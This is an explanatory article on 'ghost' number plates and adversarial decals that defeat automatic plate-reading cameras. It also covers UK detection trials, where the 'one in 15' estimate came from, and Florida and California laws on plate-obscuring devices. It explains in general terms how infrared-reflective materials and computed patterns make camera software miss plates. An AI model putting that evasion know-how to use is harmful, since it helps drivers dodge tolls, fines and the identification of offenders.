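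People see a plate by visible light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Many plate readers instead use near infrared, which lies just beyond red and is invisible to people. The camera has its own infrared lamp, which lights the plate even at night without dazzling drivers. The plate's reflective background sends this light back towards the camera, but the characters return very little, so they appear dark against a bright rectangle.

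A simple measure of contrast shows how the two views can differ:

$$C=\frac{|B-K|}{B+K}$$

Contrast is (B − K)/(B + K), where B is the amount of light that reaches the observer from the background and K is the amount from the characters. Suppose a normal plate returns 80 units from the background and 5 from the characters. The contrast is 75/85, or about 0.88. If an altered plate returned 40 and 35 units in infrared, the contrast would be 5/75, or about 0.07, and the characters would almost vanish. The same plate could still have a contrast of 0.88 in visible light, because a material that looks black or clear to people may behave quite differently in infrared.

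A ghost plate keeps its characters out of the picture, so better software can't read them. A retrained model may be able to read a plate with a computed pattern, because the information is still in the picture. A ghost plate also works without access to the plate reader's parameters, which the designers of the Texas border needed. But an ordinary colour camera may read a ghost plate easily.

| Plate | What a person reads | What goes wrong in the plate reader |
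|---|---|---|
| Ghost plate | The car's own number | The infrared picture lacks some or all characters |
| Plate with a successful computed pattern | The car's own number | The software misreads or misses a plate that the picture shows |
| Cloned plate | Another car's number | Nothing: it correctly reads the false number |

The human review that Gilmer and colleagues counted on fails if the only picture is infrared and shows no characters. A police officer standing behind the car could still read the number and write it down.

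### What the plate standard requires

British plates have black characters on a reflective background, white at the front of the car and yellow at the back. The law sets the characters' font, size and spacing, which helps people and machines tell them apart. The materials must meet a British Standard, currently BS AU 145e.

The standard has not ended disputes over character design. *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, an article by Regtransfers, a dealer in personalised registrations, describes a dispute over raised plastic characters, sold as "3D" and "4D" plates. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which registers vehicles, had said raised characters were legal if they met the standard. Its chief executive, Tim Moss, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the problem had "gotten out of hand". He hoped people would be unable to buy such plates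 from sometime in 2026.

Raised characters have sides as well as a front, so their outline in a picture can change with the position of the camera and its lamp. A plate with raised characters is not necessarily a ghost plate, but the inquiry's report called the standard "open to interpretation" and recommended banning raised characters.

The standard for police cameras requires a newly installed camera to capture 98% of the registrations that meet the reflective requirements, according to Highways Magazine's *The AiQ*, which is based on an interview with a camera maker. Plates with the wrong reflective properties don't count towards the 98%, so a camera could miss every ghost plate and still pass.

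### Finding a plate that looks normal

Greater Manchester Police began using handheld infrared viewers in October 2024 to see what the cameras see, according to the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025). Manchester City Council paid £8,100 for 60 of the viewers. By the time of the report, the force had identified 230 vehicles with ghost plates, 130 of them registered in its own area. Some had been involved in armed robberies, burglaries or collisions.

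The viewers also show which characters are hidden, so officers can search for the car using the characters the cameras still record. If two letters are missing, at most 26 × 26 = 676 registrations fit, and the car's make and colour narrow the list.

The viewers don't work properly in daylight, probably because sunlight contains so much infrared. The College rates the practice as "untested", and the force finds it hard to track how many penalty notices have resulted. Still, the need for a special viewer supports the claim that officers can't reliably recognise these plates by eye, although this evidence comes from practical experience rather than controlled experiments like those on eyeglasses and road signs.

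A fixed camera can automatically compare infrared and colour pictures of the same car. If the characters are clear in colour but missing in infrared, the software flags the plate, and it may be able to read the number from the colour picture. Worn or damaged material could also reflect infrared poorly, so a mismatch is stronger evidence that the plate is faulty than that the driver is dishonest.

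SlashGear's *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* reports trials of a ghost-plate camera made by MAV Systems. Some of the trials had lasted nearly two years by September 2026. Police detected between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day at some busy sites, but those counts are hard to interpret without the number of vehicles that passed. On a road with 30,000 vehicles a day, 300 detections would be 1% of traffic and 3,000 would be 10%. An independent test would also have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged plates by hand.

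Repeated sightings of the same car can inflate a count as well. A West Midlands Police pilot recorded ghost plates 4,335 times in its first fortnight, according to GB News' *Revolutionary technology deployed to target Ulez and traffic offenders*. IOTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025) seems to report the same result, but describes it as more than 4,000 non-compliant plates at one place in Birmingham. If each car passed the camera twice a day for the fortnight, about 155 cars would account for all 4,335 detections.

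Sarah Coombes, a Labour MP who campaigns on illegal plates, wants public bodies to stop buying cameras that can't read ghost plates. She said this on a visit to MAV Systems, according to Highways News' *Labour MP Sarah Coombes visits MAV Systems to discuss ghost plates solutions*. The company would benefit from such a policy, but the technical argument is sound, because a camera that records visible light as well as infrared removes much of the advantage of a plate that only people can read.

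### Where "one car in 15" comes from

People who repeat the estimate that one car in 15 has such a plate usually cite *Ghosts on the road* (2025), a report by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers, not official committees of Parliament. A summary of the report says that as many as one in 15 vehicles "may carry modified, non-compliant plates", including ghost plates. The report did not produce this figure. In a passage that Regtransfers quotes, it credits "recent reports" and says that the plates may be illegible to cameras.

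The number had already appeared in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (October 2023). Fraser Sampson, who was about to leave that post, wrote that "one recent estimate" put the share of drivers using anti-camera technology at one in 15. He didn't name the source.

It was probably a check at a single camera near Gatwick Airport. A month before Sampson's letter, Chapman (2023), in *Mr Loophole issues urgent warning over ‘foolish’ number plate offence*, reported an investigation by Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner, which found that 41 of the 683 plates tested on a dual carriageway had some kind of anti-camera technology. That is 6.0%, or one in 16.7, though the article gave it as one in 15.

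Sampson was very likely repeating the Gatwick result, because the dates and numbers fit so well. Auto Express' *New tech to crack down on drivers using ‘stealth plates’* presents the two as separate estimates, but they probably don't support each other independently.

Even if the 683 vehicles had been a random sample, the result would be imprecise. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is

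$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{683}}\approx0.009$$

Two standard errors either side of 6% gives a range of about 4% to 8% of cars. This range accounts for chance but not for any bias from the choice of road.

The choice of road may matter more, because airports are likely places to find ghost plates. Greater Manchester Police called Manchester Airport a hot spot, where taxi drivers used ghost plates to avoid parking fees. Highways News' *NOW Wireless completes ‘ghost plate’ detection trial with Surrey Police* links the many ghost plates in Surrey to drop-off charges in the region. The rate near Gatwick may therefore be well above the national one. But Highways News' *“Two million” doctoring number plates to avoid ULEZ* repeated a national figure of two million motorists, which matches 6% of about 33 million cars.

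The meaning of the estimate has also changed. The Gatwick check counted material that could defeat a camera. The parliamentary report applies its figure to "illegible" plates in one passage and to "modified, non-compliant" plates in the summary. Lancefield (2025), in *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to ‘national security’*, uses both "modified in some way" and "designed to evade". A plate modified with the wrong font may still be easy for a camera to read, and a plate may be illegible only because it is dirty.

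Other figures don't establish the national rate either. Police recorded 21,683 incidents involving illegal or non-compliant plates in 2024, according to Road Safety GB's *Thousands of drivers using illegal ‘ghost plates’ to dodge speed cameras* (2025). That is about 1% of two million, but it includes plates with the wrong font or spacing and omits any that police failed to notice.

Transport for London found much higher rates in its checks. Motor Finance Online reports that 41% of 1,000 vehicles had non-compliant plates, as did 38% of 800 vehicles checked later. These rates are six times the supposed national average, which shows how much the result depends on which vehicles inspectors check. The article presents the fall from 41% to 38% as a sign of progress, but with samples that size, a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

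The parliamentary inquiry was not an independent check on the earlier claims. Sampson and Porter both signed Vehicle Identification Group's *Letter to Sarah Coombes* (2025), which called for reform of the plate system ahead of a House of Commons event that June. The plate makers' trade association, which could gain from tighter control of sellers, helped fund the inquiry. The concern may still be justified, but the evidence supports only a rate of about 6% at one camera near an airport. Reports including Jervis's *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* and Carwow's *What are ‘ghost’ and ‘cloned’ plates* (2026) still repeated the national claim in autumn 2026.

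### Tougher policing, but no decision on penalties

Breaking regulation 11 carries a fine of up to £1,000, but the penalty is often £100. BNMA, the plate makers' association, reports Coombes's complaint that this is less than many speeding or parking fines. The association also says that any plate that can't be read in near infrared is illegal. The regulation doesn't mention infrared, but the phrase "any other device" is broad enough to support that view, and the separate ban on reflective material may cover these plates anyway.

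As part of the government's Road Safety Strategy, the Department for Transport asked in *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) whether driving with incorrect, altered or false plates should lead to penalty points and seizure of the vehicle. Points would matter more than a small fine to many drivers, because enough points lead to disqualification. The document set out no preferred option. The Welsh Government's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) lists the consultation as running from 7 January to 31 March and the responses as under review.

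On 5 September 2026, the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* announced money for a National Roads Policing Coordination Centre. The centre helps police forces in England share intelligence and data, and its work includes trials of goggles that detect plates altered to defeat cameras. A criminologist is involved in its work on illegal plates, according to Keele University's *Keele criminologist helping shape national response to illegal number plates*. The College of Policing rated Greater Manchester's use of infrared viewers as untested, so independent evaluation would be useful.

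The announcement did not change the law. *Crackdown on illegal number plates*, from the BVRLA, the vehicle rental and leasing trade body, said the government was still considering stronger penalties. The government seems not to have made a decision since. Interia's *Kierowca widzi numer, kamera ma problem. Policja wykrywa przerobione tablice*, a Polish report online in November 2026, still described the new British penalties as planned.

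## Florida's ban on interfering with detection and recording

Florida forbids putting anything on or around a license plate that makes its number harder to detect or record. A plate can break this rule even if everyone on the road can read it. Like the Texas statute, Florida's mentions "detectability", but it also covers interference with "the ability to record", a phrase that fits cameras much better than eyes.

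House Bill 253 turned this offence into a crime and created a second crime covering devices that obscure plates. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), and it took effect on 1 October 2025. Drivers and police then argued for months about ordinary plate frames, and the legislature narrowed the rules, effective 1 October 2026.

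### Material on a plate and devices for a car

Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes forbids altering the original appearance of a plate by defacing it, changing its colour "or in any other manner". It also forbids applying a substance, light, spray, covering or other material "onto or around any license plate" that interferes with the plate. In the 2025 text, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates* (2025), this meant interfering with the legibility, angular visibility or detectability of "any feature or detail", or with the ability to record it.

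The section's wording on detection and recording predates 2025. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) changed only the penalty there, from a base fine of $60 for a traffic infraction to up to 60 days in jail. The offence had also carried criminal penalties until October 2010, notes J. David Marsey, a lawyer and former police officer who advises police agencies. In *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), he describes the 2025 change as a return to the old penalty.

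Section 320.262, which was new, defines a "license plate obscuring device" as any manual, electronic or mechanical device made or modified to go on a vehicle for one of four purposes. These are switching between plates, flipping a plate out of sight, interfering with the legibility, angular visibility or detectability of the plate's "primary features or details", and interfering with the ability to record them. Primary features include the plate number and the validation sticker, which shows that the owner has paid the registration fees.

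| | Section 320.061 | Section 320.262 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Changes to a plate, and material on or around it | Devices for vehicles |
| Protected in the 2025 text | Any feature or detail | Primary features or details |
| Test | Whether the material interferes | Whether the device's purpose is to interfere |
| Knowledge | The person must break the rule knowingly | Not mentioned |
| Possession alone | No offence | An offence |

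To convict someone of applying a computed pattern as interfering material under section 320.061, a prosecutor has to show that the pattern actually interfered. A pattern that fooled no camera would not meet that requirement, though it might still have altered the plate's appearance. Section 320.262 depends on a device's purpose, so a device that doesn't work could still be covered.

The word "knowingly" protects a driver whose dealer fitted a frame without asking, but it does little for someone who bought a decal because it confuses plate readers. Section 320.262 doesn't contain the word, although a court might still require proof that the owner knew what the device was.

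The Florida House of Representatives' *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025) gives the maximum penalties.

| Conduct | Offence | Jail or prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering a plate or applying interfering material | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days | $500 |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days | $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor | 1 year | $1,000 |
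| Using one to help commit a crime, or to avoid detection or arrest for it | Third-degree felony | 5 years | $5,000 |

The felony requires another crime, so a driver who fits a device just to stay out of a camera's database would commit only a misdemeanor by possessing it.

### An arrest over the letter S

Many drivers have a frame from a car dealer or sports team that covers the edge of the plate. According to some headlines, most of these frames were now illegal, but Jacksonville Today's *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (2025) called that "not entirely true".

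Official advice on plate frames varied. Police in Casselberry promised not to arrest people for "a basic, simple plate frame", according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law*. The City of Weston told drivers that a frame must not cover any part of the state's name. Police in Tallahassee told Chaney, a local television reporter, that frames hiding the word "Florida" were violations. Police in Davie arrested a driver whose frame covered the first S of "Sunshine State", the slogan at the bottom of the plate. Osprey Observer's *Florida clarifies license plate frame law after confusion* (2026) reports that the arrest was invalid.

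On 12 December 2025, Kerner, the head of Florida's motor-vehicle department, sent a memo to every police agency in the state. He wrote that the law allowed a frame if it left the plate's number and the decal in the top right-hand corner visible. The department did not consider the information at the bottom a primary feature. A frame could also cover part of the top, as long as police could still identify which state had issued the plate. The driver in Davie would have been within these limits.

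In the memo, however, Kerner was interpreting the phrase "primary features", which appeared only in section 320.262. At the time, section 320.061 protected "any feature or detail", and a slogan is plainly a detail. So a driver could follow the memo and still break the literal wording of the older section.

Kerner also cited a 2019 appeal ruling that allowed a frame, describing it as a decision on section 320.061. Marsey discusses what is evidently the same case, *State v. Morris*, as a decision on section 316.605, which requires the writing on a plate to be "plainly visible and legible" from 100 feet. According to Marsey, no Florida court had ruled on how section 320.061 applies to frames.

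Courts had been fairly tolerant of frames under the 100-foot rule. In *State v. St. Jean* (1997), a frame hid the name of the county. The judges doubted that anyone could read that name from 100 feet even on a bare plate, so applying the rule strictly would have made uncovered plates unlawful too. In *Morris*, a dealer's frame covered part of the slogan and a web address, but the judges found that the plate was still clearly visible. Both courts threw out the evidence police found after the stops. In *Williams v. State* (2020), the plate was too obstructed to read, and the court allowed the evidence.

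These judges were concerned with whether people could identify the car. None of the three cases involved a plate that people could read but cameras could not.

Marsey also warned police not to take drivers into custody for obscured plates. In *Jenkins v. State* (2012), officers had arrested a man over a tinted plate cover, when the offence was still a misdemeanor. An appeal court held that they should have issued a criminal citation instead, because they weren't present when the cover went on. Since an officer will rarely see anyone apply an adversarial decal, the same reasoning would protect most drivers who have one from a roadside arrest, though not from the charge.

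### The narrower text of October 2026

The Miami Herald wrote that the legislature had "created a mess". Lawmakers addressed it in Senate Bill 488, a broad transportation bill that Governor Ron DeSantis signed in April 2026 (Talcott, 2026, *New Florida license plate law takes effect this year*). The Senate passed the bill 36–0 and the House passed it 108–1.

In the current text of section 320.061 on the Florida Senate's website, the ban on interfering material protects only the plate's number and validation sticker. The phrase "any feature or detail" no longer appears. A proposed amendment (Florida Senate, 2026) would have protected the "primary features" instead, so the final wording is narrower than that proposal. The section still bans altering a plate's original appearance.

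The section also has a new exemption for using a "license plate frame or decorative border" that doesn't "obscure the visibility" of the number or the sticker. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-39* (2026) added a matching exemption to section 320.262 and revised the definition of an obscuring device, but left the penalties unchanged.

### Three objects under the current text

| Object | Likely position since October 2026 | Basis |
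|---|---|---|
| Marks that hide a character | Unlawful if the driver knows about them | Plain wording |
| Dots that leave the plate readable to people | Probably unlawful | Inference from the wording |
| A pattern beside the plate that covers nothing | Possibly lawful, though probably unlawful in the previous year | Inference from the wording |

The ban applies most clearly to marks that hide a character. Imitation mud is a substance on the plate, it makes the number harder to read, and it changes the plate's appearance. It may be hard to prove that a driver acted knowingly, because real mud gets on plates without the driver's help. But section 316.605 also requires plates to be free of grease and "other obscuring matter", and the passage that Marsey quotes doesn't mention knowledge, so a driver whose plate got dirty by accident could still get a ticket.

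The dots are the subject of a public dispute. Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, demonstrated a decal that leaves a license plate fully readable to people. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* reports that the plate is also legible in the camera's picture, but the software often fails to classify it as a plate and doesn't log it. The article gives no success rate, and it is unclear which cameras the decal works on.

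Carscoops is probably right that a driver could go to jail under the 2025 law for using the decal, but its article treats the two sections as one. It describes an obscuring device as one that interferes with "any feature" of a plate, a phrase from section 320.061, and omits the requirement about the device's purpose. It also suggests that protecting plate readers matters more under the law than a driver's intent, although section 320.061 punishes only people who break it knowingly.

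A prosecutor's best argument is that a decal makes the number harder to detect if it causes the software to miss the plate. The argument about recording is weaker because the camera has stored a picture in which anyone can read the number, so a defendant could say that the camera recorded the plate and the software then failed to use the picture. The 2026 changes don't help the defendant much, since the number is still protected and a decal on the plate is neither a frame nor a border.

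A prosecutor might not need to mention cameras. Section 320.061 also bans altering a plate's original appearance, whether or not the change interferes with anything, and sticking dots on a plate arguably alters it. The defence would be that people can't see the difference, which is a stronger argument the harder the decal is to see. Carscoops writes that most people probably couldn't spot it without help.

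Whether the decal is an obscuring device under section 320.262 is less certain. Unlike a plate flipper, a sticker has no mechanism, and "manual" might mean either fitted by hand or operated by hand. Jacksonville Today gives anti-camera covers as an example of what the section prohibits, and a cover needn't have moving parts either. If a sticker counts, owning one is a crime even if it is never used, and selling one could lead to a year in jail.

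Kalidasu and Ganapathy defended the pattern beside the plate as lawful in Texas. In Florida, it would have carried a serious legal risk before October 2026. The ban applied to material "around" a plate, where they put their border, and their own tests showed that the border lowered a detector's confidence. Marsey thought that even an ordinary frame might count as "other material" around a plate.

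The new exemption may have reversed this. Section 320.061 lists legibility, angular visibility, detectability and recording separately, but the exemption mentions only visibility. On that reading, a border that leaves the whole number in view is lawful even if it makes a plate reader fail. Legislators wanted to exempt dealers' frames, but they may have accidentally legalised an adversarial design that stays off the plate.

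A prosecutor could argue that a border computed to defeat cameras isn't "decorative", but the exemption applies that word to the border, and a driver might call the object a frame. A better argument is that the legislature did not intend this result. The Florida Senate's *SB 488* summarises the change as clarifying the existing prohibition, and a court might read "visibility" broadly enough to include cameras. The driver seems to have the better argument on the wording alone, but relying on it before a court has ruled would be unwise.

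The matching exemption in section 320.262 covers the "use" of a frame or border, but the misdemeanors in that section are buying, possessing, making and selling. Taken literally, the exemption would let a driver use a border but not possess one. A court would probably extend it to possession, because nobody can use a frame without having it. It is much less clear whether a company could sell a border designed to defeat plate readers.

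### California and the question of whose camera

California also bans interfering with the electronic reading of plates, but it specifies which reading devices the law protects. Section 5201.1 of its Vehicle Code forbids selling a product that obscures, or is intended to obscure, a plate from people or from certain electronic devices. It also forbids driving with such a product, and altering a plate to avoid visual or electronic capture by law enforcement. Section 5201 lists the devices as those that state or local police operate, those at toll facilities, and roadside sensors that measure exhaust emissions.

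Section 5201 prohibits frames and borders, among other objects, from impairing a reading by these devices. So a border that defeated a police plate reader would probably be unlawful in California even if it covered nothing, while Florida's exemption might protect it.

Florida's text is broader in another way, because it isn't limited by who owns the camera. As worded, it makes it an offence to interfere with plate recording by a shopping centre's private reader as well as by a toll camera. California's penalty under section 5201.1 is a fine, whereas Florida's offences can lead to jail.

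### Should a plate have to be readable by machines?

The case for Florida's approach starts from the fact that a license plate's only function is to identify a vehicle. Cameras now do much of the identifying, including at automatic toll gates. FOX 35 Orlando reports that police in Casselberry said the law would help them catch hit-and-run drivers, prevent toll violations, fight fraud and vehicle theft, and make sure that automated systems can read plates.

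A rule that protected only people's ability to read plates would allow a plate that looks perfect at a traffic stop but never appears in a toll record. Some attacks also make plate readers return a valid number that belongs to another driver, who may then receive the bill.

Critics say the offence is too broad. The right-to-repair campaigner Louis Rossmann argued that Florida had criminalised tools that challenge surveillance systems, even when people can still identify the car and nobody uses the tool to commit a crime. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) objects that something as trivial as a tinted plate cover can now bring a criminal record. The same offence was a crime before 2010, so the penalty is less new than the campaign suggests, but far fewer cameras were reading plates then.

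Rossmann's objection is strongest against section 320.262, because that section punishes possession and has no exception for research. Someone who alters pictures of plates on a computer faces little legal risk, since nothing goes on or around a real plate. But digital results don't reliably predict what happens on a road, so a researcher eventually has to print the object and put it on a car. If the object counts as a device, the researcher may commit an offence by owning it, even if the purpose is to warn the plate reader's manufacturer, as Zha and colleagues did after their tests with lamps.

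Protest is a harder case because a driver who objects to a record of every journey isn't necessarily trying to avoid tolls. But the driver's decal may defeat both a tracking network and the camera that might identify a hit-and-run driver, so the reasons for using it don't reduce the harm to anyone else.

Limits on what camera owners may do with their records would answer part of this complaint without making plates unreadable. The Florida House of Representatives' *Transportation* (2026) describes a 2026 bill that proposed such limits for private plate readers. Owners could use the readers only on their own property and for purposes related to public safety. They couldn't sell or share the data except in listed circumstances, and would normally have to delete it within 30 days. Unauthorised use or release of protected data could bring a fine of up to $2,000. These limits would not have applied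 to police cameras, which are a large part of what the critics object to.

The legislature could also have required proof that a person meant to avoid a toll, a fine or the police, and exempted tests carried out with permission. Those changes would have protected researchers and people who own a decal out of curiosity. The proof requirement would also have made toll evaders harder to convict, because any of them could claim to be protesting.
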